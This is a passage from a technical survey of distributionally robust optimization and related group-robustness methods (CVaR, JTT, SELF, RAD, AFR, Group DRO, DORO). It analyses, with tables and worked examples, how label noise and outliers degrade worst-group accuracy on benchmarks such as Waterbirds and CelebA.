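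Training uses a smooth loss, such as the logistic loss, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Hu and colleagues' second theorem covers many such losses. It shows that if the model can represent any function and has unlimited data, DRO has a solution that predicts the same classes as the best ordinary classifier. Similarly, CVaR raised the predicted probability that each of the ten landbirds was a waterbird to 50%, but never made "waterbird" the more likely class.

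Real models are limited, and Hu and colleagues' third theorem applies to such models when they have a single output score. They prove that ordinary training with a steeper loss could settle on any solution that DRO training settles on. A steeper loss has a slope that grows faster as the loss gets larger. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. Steeper losses are more sensitive to outliers, and Hu and colleagues conclude that this sensitivity does more harm than good in classification.

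They also compared ERM with KL-DRO on eight datasets, using linear models and 50 random splits of the data. DRO had a higher average error on all eight, by between 0.1 and 5.6 percentage points. It mostly did no better on the worst mix of subpopulations either, where an improvement would have made the higher average error acceptable. DRO's error under the worst mix was higher than ERM's on all four datasets where they created hidden subcategories within the classes. In letter recognition, for example, DRO's error was 60.1% and ERM's was 52.1%. When they gave DRO the subcategory labels and made it weight whole subcategories, its error fell to 43.0%.

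They suggest sensitivity to outliers as the explanation, but they didn't add or remove any outliers to test it. DRO without group labels doesn't always fail. Levy and colleagues, who also used linear models, found that it generalized better than ERM on digits and ImageNet, and Liu and colleagues found that CVaR raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA. A steeper loss changes which examples a model with limited capacity fits, and sometimes those are minority examples.

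The success of weighting whole groups is consistent with the noise explanation. Suppose the 30 mislabeled examples in the dataset of 1,000 all come from the majority. The majority's average loss is then 0.19, while the minority's is 1.0. A method that weights whole groups therefore shifts weight to the minority, because the majority's 920 ordinary examples dilute the losses of the mislabeled ones. Without group labels, examples are weighted individually, so the losses of the mislabeled ones are not diluted.

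### Removing and adding noise on COMPAS

Zhai and colleagues tested the outlier explanation on COMPAS. They trained a small two-layer network with ERM, CVaR and χ²-DRO on the 5,049 training cases and tracked its average accuracy and its accuracy on the worst of four groups. Both DRO methods did worse than ERM on both measures, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. But their training and test losses fell steadily, so the optimization was working.

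They then tried to remove the outliers by training a model with ERM, deleting the 200 training cases with the highest loss, and starting again on the rest. After five rounds they had deleted 1,000 cases and had 4,049 left. On this "clean" training set, both DRO methods became stable and performed well. Finally, they flipped 20% of the labels in the clean set at random. ERM got only slightly worse, while both DRO methods lost much of their accuracy and became unstable again.

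The first half of this experiment is weak evidence about outliers, because Zhai and colleagues picked the "outliers" by their loss. They acknowledge that this may miss some outliers and delete some good data, and on COMPAS it probably deleted a lot. ERM gets about 31% of the test cases wrong, and whether someone reoffends depends on many things the dataset doesn't record. Many of the 1,000 deleted cases may have been ambiguous examples with correct labels, where someone reoffended although their record suggested they wouldn't, or the reverse.

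Deleting the 20% of examples with the highest loss would also help DRO for a simpler reason, which applies whether or not those examples are noisy. DRO differs from ERM only in the extra weight it gives to high-loss examples. Removing the most extreme of them makes the two training objectives more similar, so it isn't surprising that their results are closer.

The label flips are better evidence. Zhai and colleagues chose them at random, so the added noise is known, and it hurt DRO much more than ERM. The weights can explain the difference. In the tuned COMPAS runs that the paper reports separately, α was 0.5. At that value, if all the flipped cases are among the worst half, they have 40% of CVaR's weight, compared with 20% of ERM's.

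Even so, the experiment provides little evidence about small minorities. The four COMPAS groups are broad categories of race and sex, and ERM already performed almost equally well on all of them. The experiment shows that noise can make DRO worse than ERM, but it can't show whether noise takes weight away from a group that needs it. Noise experiments on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have much smaller groups, are more informative about that.

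The DRO methods also did only slightly worse than ERM on the original data when Zhai and colleagues used group labels to tune each method and pick its best epoch (one pass through the training data). Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% for ERM, 68.2% for CVaR and 67.3% for χ²-DRO. Much of the trouble in the training curves therefore comes from epochs that a user with group labels could avoid.

### Swings from epoch to epoch on CelebA

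Zhai and colleagues measured the instability on CelebA. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, for 30 epochs with each method and calculated the standard deviation of its test accuracy across epochs, in percentage points.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.7 | 8.6 |
| CVaR (α = 0.1) | 11.5 | 21.5 |
| χ²-DRO (α = 0.3) | 8.9 | 19.1 |

Worst-group accuracy varies from epoch to epoch even under ERM, partly because it is the minimum over sixteen groups, some of them small. Under CVaR it varies two and a half times as much. At their best epochs, CVaR reached a worst-group accuracy of 66.4% and ERM reached 53.9%, a difference of 12.5 points. CVaR's standard deviation across epochs is 21.5 points, so stopping at a bad epoch can erase that gain. Average accuracy hardly depends on the epoch under ERM, but it is unreliable under CVaR.

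Outliers could cause such swings. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) points out that the worst-case distribution becomes unstable when the data contain outliers. Even a smoother version of DRO, which doesn't optimize for the worst case directly, may give too much weight to batches with more outliers.

CVaR would be less stable than ERM even on clean data, because it learns from fewer examples at a time. Zhai and colleagues used batches of 400 photographs, so at α = 0.1 each update depended on only 40 of them. A typical batch has three or four blond men, and they may be among the 40 in one batch but not in the next. Levy and colleagues' analysis of CVaR supports this, since the number of gradient evaluations their method needs grows in proportion to 1/α, with or without noise.

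As a remedy for outliers, Zhai and colleagues left out the 1% of examples with the highest loss in each batch. Worst-group accuracy then fluctuated less for both DRO methods, which suggests that outliers cause some of the instability, but it still fluctuated much more than under ERM. Either some harmful examples remained after the trimming, or much of the instability comes from training on so few examples at once.

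## Upweighting misclassified examples, and what label noise costs it

DRO reselects high-loss examples at every training step. Just Train Twice (JTT) and several later methods instead train a first model, collect the examples it misclassifies into an error set, and upweight that fixed set while training the final model. This works better than CVaR on the clean benchmarks, but a mislabeled example in the error set keeps its extra weight until training ends.

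### The error set in Just Train Twice

JTT adds two settings to ordinary training: the number of epochs T for the first model (50 on Waterbirds) and the extra weight λ for the examples that this model misclassifies. Training the second model minimizes λ times the summed loss over the misclassified examples, plus the summed loss over the rest. A user tries several values of T and λ and keeps the second model with the best worst-group accuracy on the group-labeled validation set.

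T limits how long the first model trains, and so how much it memorizes. If the model trains for too long, it can fit every training example, leaving the error set empty. Liu and colleagues found that JTT did well on Waterbirds when T was between 40 and 60, and worse when T was lower or higher.

They also compared the error sets with the true groups. In the table, recall is the share of the worst group that is in the error set, and precision is the share of the error set that belongs to the worst group.

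| Measure | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group's share of training data | 1.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
| Precision of the error set | 19.1% | 9.4% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Recall of the error set | 87.5% | 94.7% | 67.1% | 96.9% |

Recall is mostly high, but even with clean labels, most of each error set comes from other groups. The Waterbirds figures imply an error set of about 257 images, 49 of them waterbirds on land. About a quarter are landbirds on water, the other minority group. More than half are waterbirds on water, for which the background predicts the correct label. Liu and colleagues suspect that class imbalance makes a briefly trained model predict "landbird" too often, since only 23% of the training images are waterbirds. The waterbirds on water still help, as worst-group accuracy dropped from 86.7% to 80.7% when Liu and colleagues removed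 them from the error set.

In another test, they replaced every image in the error set with a random image from the same group, and worst-group accuracy hardly changed (86.0%). So the number of images from each group matters, but not which images they are. JTT in effect roughly reweights the groups, using the first model's errors in place of group labels.

Keeping the error set fixed also matters. Liu and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 77.1% when they recomputed the set from the current model every 10 epochs, and 88.6% when they recomputed it every 50. Under CVaR, the worst group's share of the selected examples on Waterbirds swung between 1% and 10% during training.

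### Errors, disagreement and loss in the last layer

Several later methods avoid training a whole network twice by keeping a trained network's features and retraining only its last layer, a linear classifier, usually on held-out data. These methods include SELF, RAD, AFR and the method of Ghaznavi and colleagues, which uses the highest-loss and lowest-loss examples. *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) gives simplified versions of SELF and RAD.

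- SELF (selective last-layer finetuning) collects the held-out examples that the network misclassifies, keeps those with the highest loss, and balances the classes. It then continues training the last layer on these examples alone. Other versions of SELF use disagreement instead of errors. They select examples for which the network and a more strongly regularized copy of it, such as one stopped early, predict different classes.
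- RAD (regularized annotation of domains) trains an extra last layer with a heavy penalty on its weights, so that it can use only a few features, which tend to be the spurious ones. The examples this layer misclassifies form the error set. RAD then trains the final layer on all the data and multiplies the weight of the error set by λ, as JTT does.
- AFR (automatic feature reweighting) has no error set. It weights every example, with more weight for those on which the original network does worse, and gives the classes equal total weight. A setting tuned on validation data controls how steep the weighting is.

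A wrong label is enough to put an example into the error set of RAD or the standard version of SELF, and it also raises the example's weight in AFR. Another version of SELF selects held-out examples on which two models disagree. That disagreement does not depend on the recorded label, so a wrong label alone cannot get an example selected, but SELF still uses the recorded labels of the selected examples when it retrains the last layer. Stromberg and colleagues tested only the version of SELF that selects misclassified examples.

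### How noise fills the error set

With two classes, an example can enter the error set in two ways. Either its label is right and the first model is wrong, or its label is wrong and the first model is right. (If both are wrong, they agree.) Let m be the minority's share of the data, a and b the first model's error rates on the true labels of the minority and the majority, and e = ma + (1 − m)b its overall error rate. If a share p of labels is flipped at random in every group, then

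minority's share of the error set = m[(1 − p)a + p(1 − a)] / [(1 − p)e + p(1 − e)]

The table applies this to a 5% minority and a first model that misclassifies 60% of the minority and 2% of the majority. The minority's share includes mislabeled minority examples, so the table also lists the correctly labeled ones separately.

| Label noise rate p | Size of error set (share of data) | Minority's share of error set | Correctly labeled minority | Mislabeled, either group |
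|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 61% | 61% | 0% |
| 5% | 9% | 31% | 30% | 51% |
| 10% | 14% | 21% | 19% | 68% |
| 20% | 23% | 12% | 10% | 83% |
| 30% | 32% | 8% | 7% | 89% |

Mislabeled examples outnumber correctly labeled minority examples in the error set once the noise level p exceeds about 3%. This threshold is roughly m × a, the share of the data that consists of minority examples the first model gets wrong. The error set still contains 60% of the correctly labeled minority examples at every noise level, so the problem does not show up in recall.

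The same calculation for Waterbirds starts from the 257 images in JTT's error set. If 10% of the labels were flipped and the first model stayed the same, the set would grow to about 685 images, about 454 of them mislabeled. Only 44 would be correctly labeled waterbirds on land, and their share of the set would fall from 19% to 6%.

The formula assumes that the first model has not memorized the wrong labels. If it had, it would predict them, and those examples would stay out of the error set. A network that can memorize wrong labels can usually memorize the minority examples too, so JTT stops training the first model early. The standard version of SELF meets the assumption because the network whose errors it uses was not trained on the held-out labels. RAD fits its extra layer to the same noisy labels it then uses to find errors, so it depends on the heavy weight penalty to limit memorization.

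Making the first model more resistant to noise does not solve the problem. Stromberg and colleagues trained RAD's extra layer with a loss function that resists label noise. The layer still misclassified the true minority examples at every noise level. But as noise increased, it also predicted the correct class for more mislabeled majority examples, and these filled the error set because the predictions didn't match their labels. Worst-group accuracy on CelebA fell from 80.7% at 10% noise to 46.5% at 20%.

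Selecting only the examples with the highest loss makes the label noise problem worse. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove this in *Improving group robustness under noisy labels using predictive uncertainty* for a linear model whose input has many independent binary features, all related to the class. As the number of features grows, the mislabeled share among the fraction θ of examples with the highest loss approaches at least min(1, p/θ), where p is the noise rate. With 10% noise, at least half of the top 20% are mislabeled, and so are nearly all of the top 10%. The model in this theorem predicts almost every true label correctly, so few of its high-loss examples are correctly labeled minority examples. Real minority examples are harder to classify, but the theorem describes well what happens to SELF on an accurate network.

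### When wrong labels outweigh right ones

The size of λ determines how much harm a contaminated error set does. Consider a large group of similar examples that the first model classifies correctly. A share 1 − p of them have the right label and count once. The other p have the wrong label, so they are in the error set and count λ times. The wrong labels have more total weight than the right ones if

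λ > (1 − p)/p

The threshold is 9 at 10% noise, 4 at 20% and 2.3 at 30%. Liu and colleagues used λ = 100 on Waterbirds and λ = 50 on CelebA. Above the threshold, a second model that cannot distinguish the mislabeled examples from the others should predict the wrong class for the whole group, so its accuracy there would be far below the 50% of random guessing.

This would happen mainly to majority groups, which the first model gets right. In a minority that the first model mostly gets wrong, the correctly labeled examples are also in the error set and get the same extra weight. Oh and colleagues saw this pattern in a synthetic dataset of 1,000 majority and five minority examples, where each example had a 20% chance of being given a random label. JTT learned a boundary that suited the minority and ignored the majority.

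### What noise cost JTT

Oh and colleagues then measured the effect on Waterbirds and CelebA with a ResNet-50. They flipped 10%, 20% or 30% of the training labels at random, so the noise rate was the same in every group. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent and includes two other methods that train without group labels. Learning from Failure (LfF) trains two models side by side and, when training the second, gives more weight to the examples the first does poorly on. Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA) uses the group labels of a small validation set to infer groups for the training data, then runs Group DRO on the inferred groups.

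| Dataset | Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ERM | 68.7 | 64.8 | 64.9 | 62.9 |
| Waterbirds | LfF | 71.0 | 71.0 | 72.6 | 66.0 |
| Waterbirds | JTT | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| Waterbirds | SSA | 88.7 | 87.2 | 80.3 | 74.7 |
| CelebA | ERM | 48.7 | 47.7 | 48.0 | 48.5 |
| CelebA | LfF | 78.8 | 8.0 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| CelebA | JTT | 82.2 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 15.1 |
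| CelebA | SSA | 89.9 | 73.5 | 67.4 | 63.2 |

On Waterbirds, JTT beat ERM by 15.9 points with clean labels but trailed it by 60.2 points at 30% label noise. ERM itself lost 5.8 points between the two settings, so JTT lost 81.9 points in total. On CelebA, JTT went from 33.5 points ahead of ERM to 33.4 points behind, while ERM lost 0.2 points. At 10% noise, JTT was already 8.3 points worse than ERM on Waterbirds but still 27.1 points better on CelebA.

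The average accuracies suggest that JTT learned many labels reversed. On Waterbirds with 30% label noise, its average accuracy was 10.7%, while ERM's was 89.3%. Neglecting the minority groups could not lower average accuracy this much, because they are a small part of the data.

The threshold for λ does not fully explain the results, however. Liu and colleagues' value for CelebA, λ = 50, is well above the threshold of 9 at 10% noise, but JTT still had an average accuracy of 81.0%. Early stopping may have protected the second model there, or the runs may have used a smaller λ. At 20% noise, the worst-group accuracies on CelebA had a standard deviation of 36 points, so probably only some runs collapsed.

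With λ = 1, JTT is the same as ERM, so in principle anyone who retunes λ on clean validation data with group labels should do about as well as ERM, which label noise also harms. Keeping JTT's gain over ERM is harder, because a smaller λ reduces the harm from wrong labels but also gives less extra weight to the minority.

### Why noise can hurt ERM's worst group

ERM declines less in these experiments than theory might suggest. In *Understanding Domain Generalization*, Qiao and Low (2024) show that label noise can make ERM itself rely more on spurious correlations. They analyze a linear classifier with more parameters than examples. It can memorize any example, but each memorized example increases the size of its weights, and gradient descent favors small weights.

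The argument comes down to counting how many of n examples the classifier has to memorize. Let γ be the share of examples for which the spurious correlation holds:

1. A classifier that uses the real features has to memorize only the mislabeled examples, which number np.
2. A classifier that uses the spurious feature has to memorize the correctly labeled minority examples and the mislabeled majority examples. Together they number n[(1 − γ)(1 − p) + γp].
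3. It gets the mislabeled minority examples for free, since their wrong label is the one the spurious feature predicts. For example, a waterbird on land that is mislabeled as a landbird fits the rule "land means landbird".
4. The real features therefore save the classifier from memorizing n(1 − γ)(1 − 2p) examples.

The same expression appears in Qiao and Low's theorem. The classifier that relies on the spurious feature has smaller weights overall if the real features need much larger weights than the spurious one and this saving is too small to offset the difference. The saving grows with more data. On Waterbirds it is 240 examples with clean labels, 192 at 10% noise and 96 at 30%. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and γ = 0.99, noise raised minority error much more than majority error.

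Real networks seem to be less affected by this. Qiao and Low point out that pretrained networks need fewer training steps, so they have less time to memorize noise. In CelebA, gender, the spurious feature, may also be harder to recognize than blond hair, whereas the theory assumes that the spurious feature is easier. A simpler reason is that ERM misclassifies about half of the blond men in CelebA even with clean labels, so its worst-group accuracy has less room to fall than that of a method that starts at 80% or 90%.

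### What noise cost the last-layer methods

Stromberg and colleagues tested SELF and RAD with uniform noise. The AFR results come from Jo, Kim and colleagues (2026), who tested several methods in *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise*. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | Method | 0% noise | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
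| Waterbirds | SELF | 92.8 | 7.6 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Waterbirds | RAD | 91.2 | 79.3 | 50.7 | 19.5 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| CelebA | SELF | 83.5 | 60.5 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| CelebA | RAD | 83.9 | 81.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
| CivilComments | SELF | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 60.0 |
| CivilComments | RAD | 81.0 | 79.3 | 77.5 | 54.4 |
| CivilComments | AFR | 66.2 | 64.6 | 65.4 | 63.3 |

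AFR's accuracies on CivilComments are not comparable with the other two. Jo and colleagues take the minimum accuracy over the usual sixteen groups, while Stromberg and colleagues use four groups, defined by whether a comment is toxic and whether it mentions a minority identity.

The two papers also add noise in different places. Stromberg and colleagues start from a network trained on clean labels and flip labels only in the held-out data used to retrain the last layer, so retraining causes the entire loss of accuracy. In Jo and colleagues' experiments, the original network learns from noisy labels too.

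SELF was the method most sensitive to label noise on Waterbirds. The held-out set has 1,199 images, so 10% noise means about 120 wrong labels. An accurate network gives most of these mislabeled images a very high loss, and SELF selects the examples with the highest loss. It then trains only on those, without correctly classified examples to balance them. Its worst-group accuracy of 7.6% is what one would expect from a classifier that has learned reversed labels. SELF lost much less on CelebA, where the tuned error set contained only two examples, compared with 500 on Waterbirds.

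RAD's results fit the threshold for λ surprisingly well. Stromberg and colleagues retuned λ at every noise level, but the smallest value they tried on Waterbirds and CelebA was 5, which is below the threshold at 10% noise (9) but above it at 20% (4). RAD's accuracy on CelebA fell from 81.8% at 10% noise to zero at 20%. On CivilComments, where they also tried λ = 1, RAD's accuracy was still 77.5% at 20% noise, although it fell to 54.4% at 30%. Some of RAD's worst results may therefore come from a tuning range that excluded ordinary training (λ = 1).

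With label noise, AFR lost accuracy but did not collapse. Jo and colleagues report 62.6% for ERM on clean Waterbirds, so AFR was about 26 points better than ERM without noise and lost all of that gain with noise. They did not run ERM with noise. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, ERM had 62.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise, about 10 points more than AFR, and 48.5% on CelebA, about 10 points less than AFR. These comparisons are rough because the setups differ.

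On CivilComments, AFR lost only 2.9 points. Jo and colleagues explain that tuning on clean validation data led to nearly equal weights, because steep weighting would have emphasized wrong labels. AFR still balanced the classes, which helps on this dataset because the rarest groups are toxic comments. In Waterbirds and CelebA, each class contains its own minority, and balancing the classes does not help identify it.

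### Are missing group labels the cause?

Group DRO coped poorly with label noise in Jo and colleagues' experiments, even though it knows the groups and so does not need errors to find the minority. At 30% noise, its worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 52.2% on Waterbirds, from 89.3% to 54.8% on CelebA, and from 69.0% to 50.1% on CivilComments. Its accuracy at that noise level was almost the same as AFR's on Waterbirds and lower than AFR's on the other two datasets.

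Qiao and Low, by contrast, count Group DRO among the methods with some built-in robustness to label noise. They argue that Group DRO concentrates on the worst group, which slows the memorization of wrong labels. They limit this claim to short training runs. Nothing in Group DRO's objective penalizes memorization, so a network with enough capacity will eventually memorize the noise.

Their experiments with colored digits support both parts of the claim. The task is to tell low digits from high ones, and color is the spurious feature. After 5,000 training steps with noisy labels, Group DRO was clearly better than ERM. After 20,000 steps with 25% noise, it had memorized the wrong labels, as ERM had. Group DRO reweighted two sets of training data, in which color predicted the class 90% and 80% of the time, and was not given the four combinations of color and class. Its worst "group" was therefore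 not a minority in the sense used here.

On photographs, Qiao and Low's results agree with those of Jo and colleagues. Qiao and Low gave each method the four true groups and flipped 10% of the labels. Group DRO fell from 84.9% to 61.9% on Waterbirds and from 87.6% to 63.0% on CelebA. Jo and colleagues measured 72.9% and 66.9% at the same noise level. The apparent conflict between the two papers therefore comes mostly from comparing briefly trained models on colored digits with pretrained networks on photographs. Qiao and Low conclude that robustness to noise did not clearly improve results on real data.

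Their version of ERM used the same group information to give every group equal weight, so it was not ordinary training. It did about as well as Group DRO on clean labels and lost just as much accuracy when labels were noisy. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in percent, on Waterbirds for methods that use group labels.

| Method | Source | What it trains | 0% noise | 10% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
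| Group DRO | Jo and colleagues | whole network | 90.6 | 72.9 | 52.2 |
| Group DRO | Qiao and Low | whole network | 84.9 | 61.9 | – |
| ERM with equal group weights | Qiao and Low | whole network | 86.7 | 61.4 | – |
| Group upweighting | Stromberg and colleagues | last layer | 91.6 | 90.9 | 84.8 |
| Group downsampling | Stromberg and colleagues | last layer | 92.3 | 89.5 | 78.1 |

Group upweighting weights groups in proportion to their rarity, and downsampling discards examples until all groups are equally large. Label noise hurt both far less than it hurt SELF and RAD in experiments with the same original network and noise. This is the best evidence that using errors in place of group labels causes much of the damage. Methods without group labels can perform much worse than the model they were meant to correct, and no method with group labels fell nearly that far.

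But group labels did not preserve the gain when the whole network learned from noisy labels. One reason may be that the smallest group has so few examples. If the 56 waterbirds on land have the same total weight as the 3,498 landbirds on land, each waterbird counts 62 times as much as each landbird. With 10% noise, five or six of the 56 have the wrong label, and they get the same extra weight. A large network can memorize all 56, including the mislabeled ones, which leaves Group DRO with nothing to improve. Early stopping or strong regularization prevents this on clean data, but the settings that work there may not suit noisy labels, and Jo and colleagues used the settings from the original papers.

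Another possible reason is that a flipped label can move an example into the wrong group. If groups are combinations of recorded class and background, 10% noise turns about 350 landbirds on land into "waterbirds on land", next to about 50 real ones, so 87% of the smallest group is mislabeled. Group DRO would then have to reduce the loss on landbirds with both labels, and the best compromise is a prediction near 50%, which would be consistent with an accuracy of about 52%. Qiao and Low kept the original groups when they flipped labels, so this cannot explain the drop they measured. In the validation data that Stromberg and colleagues used, half of the landbirds are on water and the smallest groups have 133 images each, so regrouping by 10% noisy labels would leave only 28% of the smallest group mislabeled.

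The features also matter. Stromberg and colleagues also tested a version of RAD that first corrects each label by a vote of similar examples, and it reached 86.9% on Waterbirds at 30% noise. Jo and colleagues ran the same method on a network trained on noisy labels and got 68.9%. Starting with a network trained on clean labels may explain much of that 18-point difference, and it probably explains some of the difference between Group DRO and the last-layer methods with group labels.

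SSA's results are another reason not to treat Group DRO's 52.2% as a general measure of how much label noise hurts. Jo and colleagues argue that SSA should share Group DRO's weakness because it runs Group DRO on inferred groups. But Oh and colleagues measured 74.7% for SSA on Waterbirds at 30% noise, over 20 points more than Jo and colleagues got for Group DRO with the real group labels. Inferred groups are unlikely to be better than real ones, so much of the difference probably comes from tuning and other details of the two setups.

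## Loss trimming, and trimming combined with DRO

Mislabeled examples tend to have the highest losses, so the most direct remedy is to leave the highest-loss examples out of training. In 2021, Zhai and colleagues combined this old idea from statistics with DRO in a method called DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimization), which trims the examples with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. The resulting model is meant to be "doubly robust", that is, robust to both outliers and group shift (a change in the proportions of the groups). In causal inference, the same term describes an unrelated kind of estimator that needs only one of its two models to be correct.

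### Huber's contamination model

In 1964, the statistician Peter Huber proposed a simple model of corrupted data:

P_train = (1 − ε)P + εP̃

Each training example comes from the clean distribution P with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from an outlier distribution P̃. The goal is to do well on P. Since P̃ can be anything, this setup covers wrong labels as well as images that don't belong in the data. For instance, flipping a share p of the labels at random gives contamination with ε = p.

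Nobody knows the true ε of a real dataset, so the user has to choose a value. Zhai and colleagues point out that the model still holds if the user sets ε too high, because some clean data can then count as part of P̃. If ε is too low, some outliers stay in the training data.

### Iterative trimming

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, give a general recipe for trimming. The ideal would be to choose the model and the set of examples to keep at the same time:

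min over θ and S of Σ ℓ(θ; z) over the examples z in S, where S holds a share 1 − ε of the data

This is hard to solve exactly, even for linear regression. Shen and Sanghavi therefore alternate between selecting the fraction 1 − ε of examples with the lowest loss under the current model and retraining the model on those examples. Each round selects from the whole dataset, so an example left out of one round can return in the next. Zhai and colleagues, by contrast, permanently removed 1,000 high-loss cases from COMPAS.

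The method relies on models learning clean examples before corrupted ones. Shen and Sanghavi observed this on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, both when 40% of the labels were wrong at random and when the errors were systematic. So in the first few rounds on CIFAR-10, they stopped training before the network could memorize the wrong labels.

With 30% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong at random, trimming raised accuracy from the 73.6% of ordinary training to 88.2%, close to the 90.7% that the same network reached when trained on the clean examples alone. With half of the labels wrong, trimming raised accuracy from 64.7% to 82.5%. It made no difference on a small set of handwritten digits with 30% random errors, where ordinary training already reached 91%.

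In these tests Shen and Sanghavi knew the share of wrong labels and trimmed five percentage points more than that. On the digits with 10% systematic errors, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.1% when they trimmed ten points more than the share of wrong labels, and to 90.6% when they trimmed fifteen more. These are average accuracies on datasets whose classes are about equally large, so they don't show how the extra trimming would affect a small group.

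Shen and Sanghavi's theory covers regression with corrupted outputs. In the linear case, if enough of the data is clean and the trimmed share exceeds the corrupted share, each round at least halves the distance to the true parameters, up to an error that depends on ordinary measurement noise. That error does not vanish as the dataset grows.

Another of their theorems is more worrying for minorities. It applies to data from several groups, each with a different relationship between input and output. If the share of data kept is smaller than one group's share, and training starts close enough to that group's relationship, trimming converges to it, again up to an error from the measurement noise. With a 90% majority and a 10% minority, trimming a little over 10% and starting near the majority's relationship would produce a model for the majority alone. Shen and Sanghavi count this as a success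 because they treat the other groups as bad data, but it would be a complete failure for a worst-group method.

### The same examples, opposite weights

Trimming and CVaR are mirror images of each other. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, make this explicit by writing both with the same set of distributions. Let 𝒬_γ(P) contain every reweighting of P in which no example gets more than 1/γ times its ordinary weight. Then

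- trimming computes the minimum of E_Q[ℓ] over Q in 𝒬_{1−ε}(P)
- CVaR computes the maximum of E_Q[ℓ] over Q in 𝒬_α(P)

The minimum comes from giving the highest-loss examples no weight, and the maximum from giving them as much as the cap allows. In the dataset of 1,000 examples (920 majority, 50 minority and 30 mislabeled), trimming with ε = 0.03 gives each mislabeled example a weight of 0, while CVaR with α = 0.05 gives each a weight of 20.

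A smoother method, introduced in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2020), replaces the average loss with (1/t)·log E[exp(tℓ)], where ℓ is an example's loss and t is a single parameter called the tilt. Each example gets a weight proportional to exp(tℓ). A positive tilt emphasizes high losses, with the same exponential weights as KL-DRO, and a negative tilt plays them down. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (2025) extends the method to data that arrive one piece at a time, and describes the tilt as a continuous trade-off between fairness and robustness.

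The 1,000 examples show why adjusting a single parameter, t, is not enough. With t = 1, the minority's share of the weight rises from 5% to 8%, but the mislabeled examples' share rises from 3% to 34%. With t = −1, the mislabeled examples' share falls to 0.2%, but the minority's falls to 2%. Any weight that only rises or only falls with the loss has this problem when the minority's losses lie between those of the majority and those of the mislabeled examples. To favor the minority, a method has to put the most weight on examples with intermediate losses.

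### How DORO works

DORO does this by nesting the two operations. Its risk is the lowest DRO risk over all the distributions that could be the clean one:

R_DORO(θ) = inf over P′ of { R_DRO(θ; P′) : P_train = (1 − ε)P′ + εP̃′ for some P̃′ }

Each candidate P′ is the training distribution with a share ε removed as possible outliers. The infimum is attained at the candidate most favorable to the current model, which is the training data without the share ε of examples with the highest losses. The DRO risk is then the expected loss under the worst reweighting of what is left. For this reason, *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* describes the trimming as an additional "optimistic" layer on top of DRO.

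Computing this over a whole dataset at every step would be slow, so Zhai and colleagues apply it to random batches of n examples:

1. Compute the loss of every example in the batch and sort the losses.
2. Drop the εn highest, rounded down to a whole number.
3. Find the threshold η that minimizes the dual form of the DRO objective on the remaining examples.
4. Hold η fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters.

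For CVaR, step 3 uses the usual dual formula. For χ²-DRO, it minimizes η + √(1 + (1/α − 1)²) times the square root of the average of max(ℓ − η, 0)². With ε = 0, the algorithm is ordinary DRO.

With CVaR-DORO's best settings on CelebA (n = 400, α = 0.2, ε = 0.005), each step drops the two photographs with the highest losses, learns from roughly the next 80, and ignores the other 318. Each step always drops two photographs, but the number of outliers varies from batch to batch. If exactly 0.5% of the photographs were outliers, about 13% of batches would contain none, and DORO would drop two good photographs from each of them. About 32% would contain three or more, so at least one outlier would remain.

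Unlike iterative trimming, DORO drops examples only from the current batch and doesn't retrain the model from scratch. A photograph dropped from one batch can count again the next time it comes up, when the model and the rest of the batch are different.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, had already published essentially the same objective as CVaR-DORO. They sort the losses from largest to smallest, leave out the top m and average those ranked from m + 1 to k. The two objectives match when m = εn and k − m = α(1 − ε)n. Their analysis also shows that, with the two cut-offs held fixed, an example contributes nothing to the objective when its loss is below the lower cut-off, an amount that rises with its loss between the two, and a constant amount above the upper one. A trimmed example therefore has no influence on the next update, and its loss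 can fall only as a side effect of learning from other examples.

Trimming the highest losses is right for mislabeled examples, but it can keep a minority example excluded, because the model does not learn from the example while its loss is too high. Trimming also makes the objective nonconvex, even for a linear model. The objective is the sum of the top k losses minus the sum of the top m, a difference of two convex functions, and the solution that training reaches can depend on where it starts.

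### The 1,000 examples with ε = 0.03

In the dataset of 1,000 examples, each mislabeled example has a loss of 3.0, each minority example 1.0 and each majority example 0.1. DORO with ε = 0.03 removes the 30 examples with the highest losses, which are exactly the mislabeled ones. The worst 5% of the remaining 970 is 48.5 examples, all from the minority, so the minority gets all of the weight, compared with 40% under plain CVaR. The objective falls from 2.2 to 1.0, which is the minority's actual risk. With the same limits as before, χ²-DRO and KL-DRO also put all their weight on the minority after this trimming, compared with 25% and 2% respectively without it.

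Halving the minority's loss lowers the CVaR-DORO objective by 0.5, compared with 0.2 under plain CVaR. Halving the loss on the mislabeled examples to 1.5 doesn't change the CVaR-DORO objective, because those examples still have the highest losses and DORO still leaves them out.

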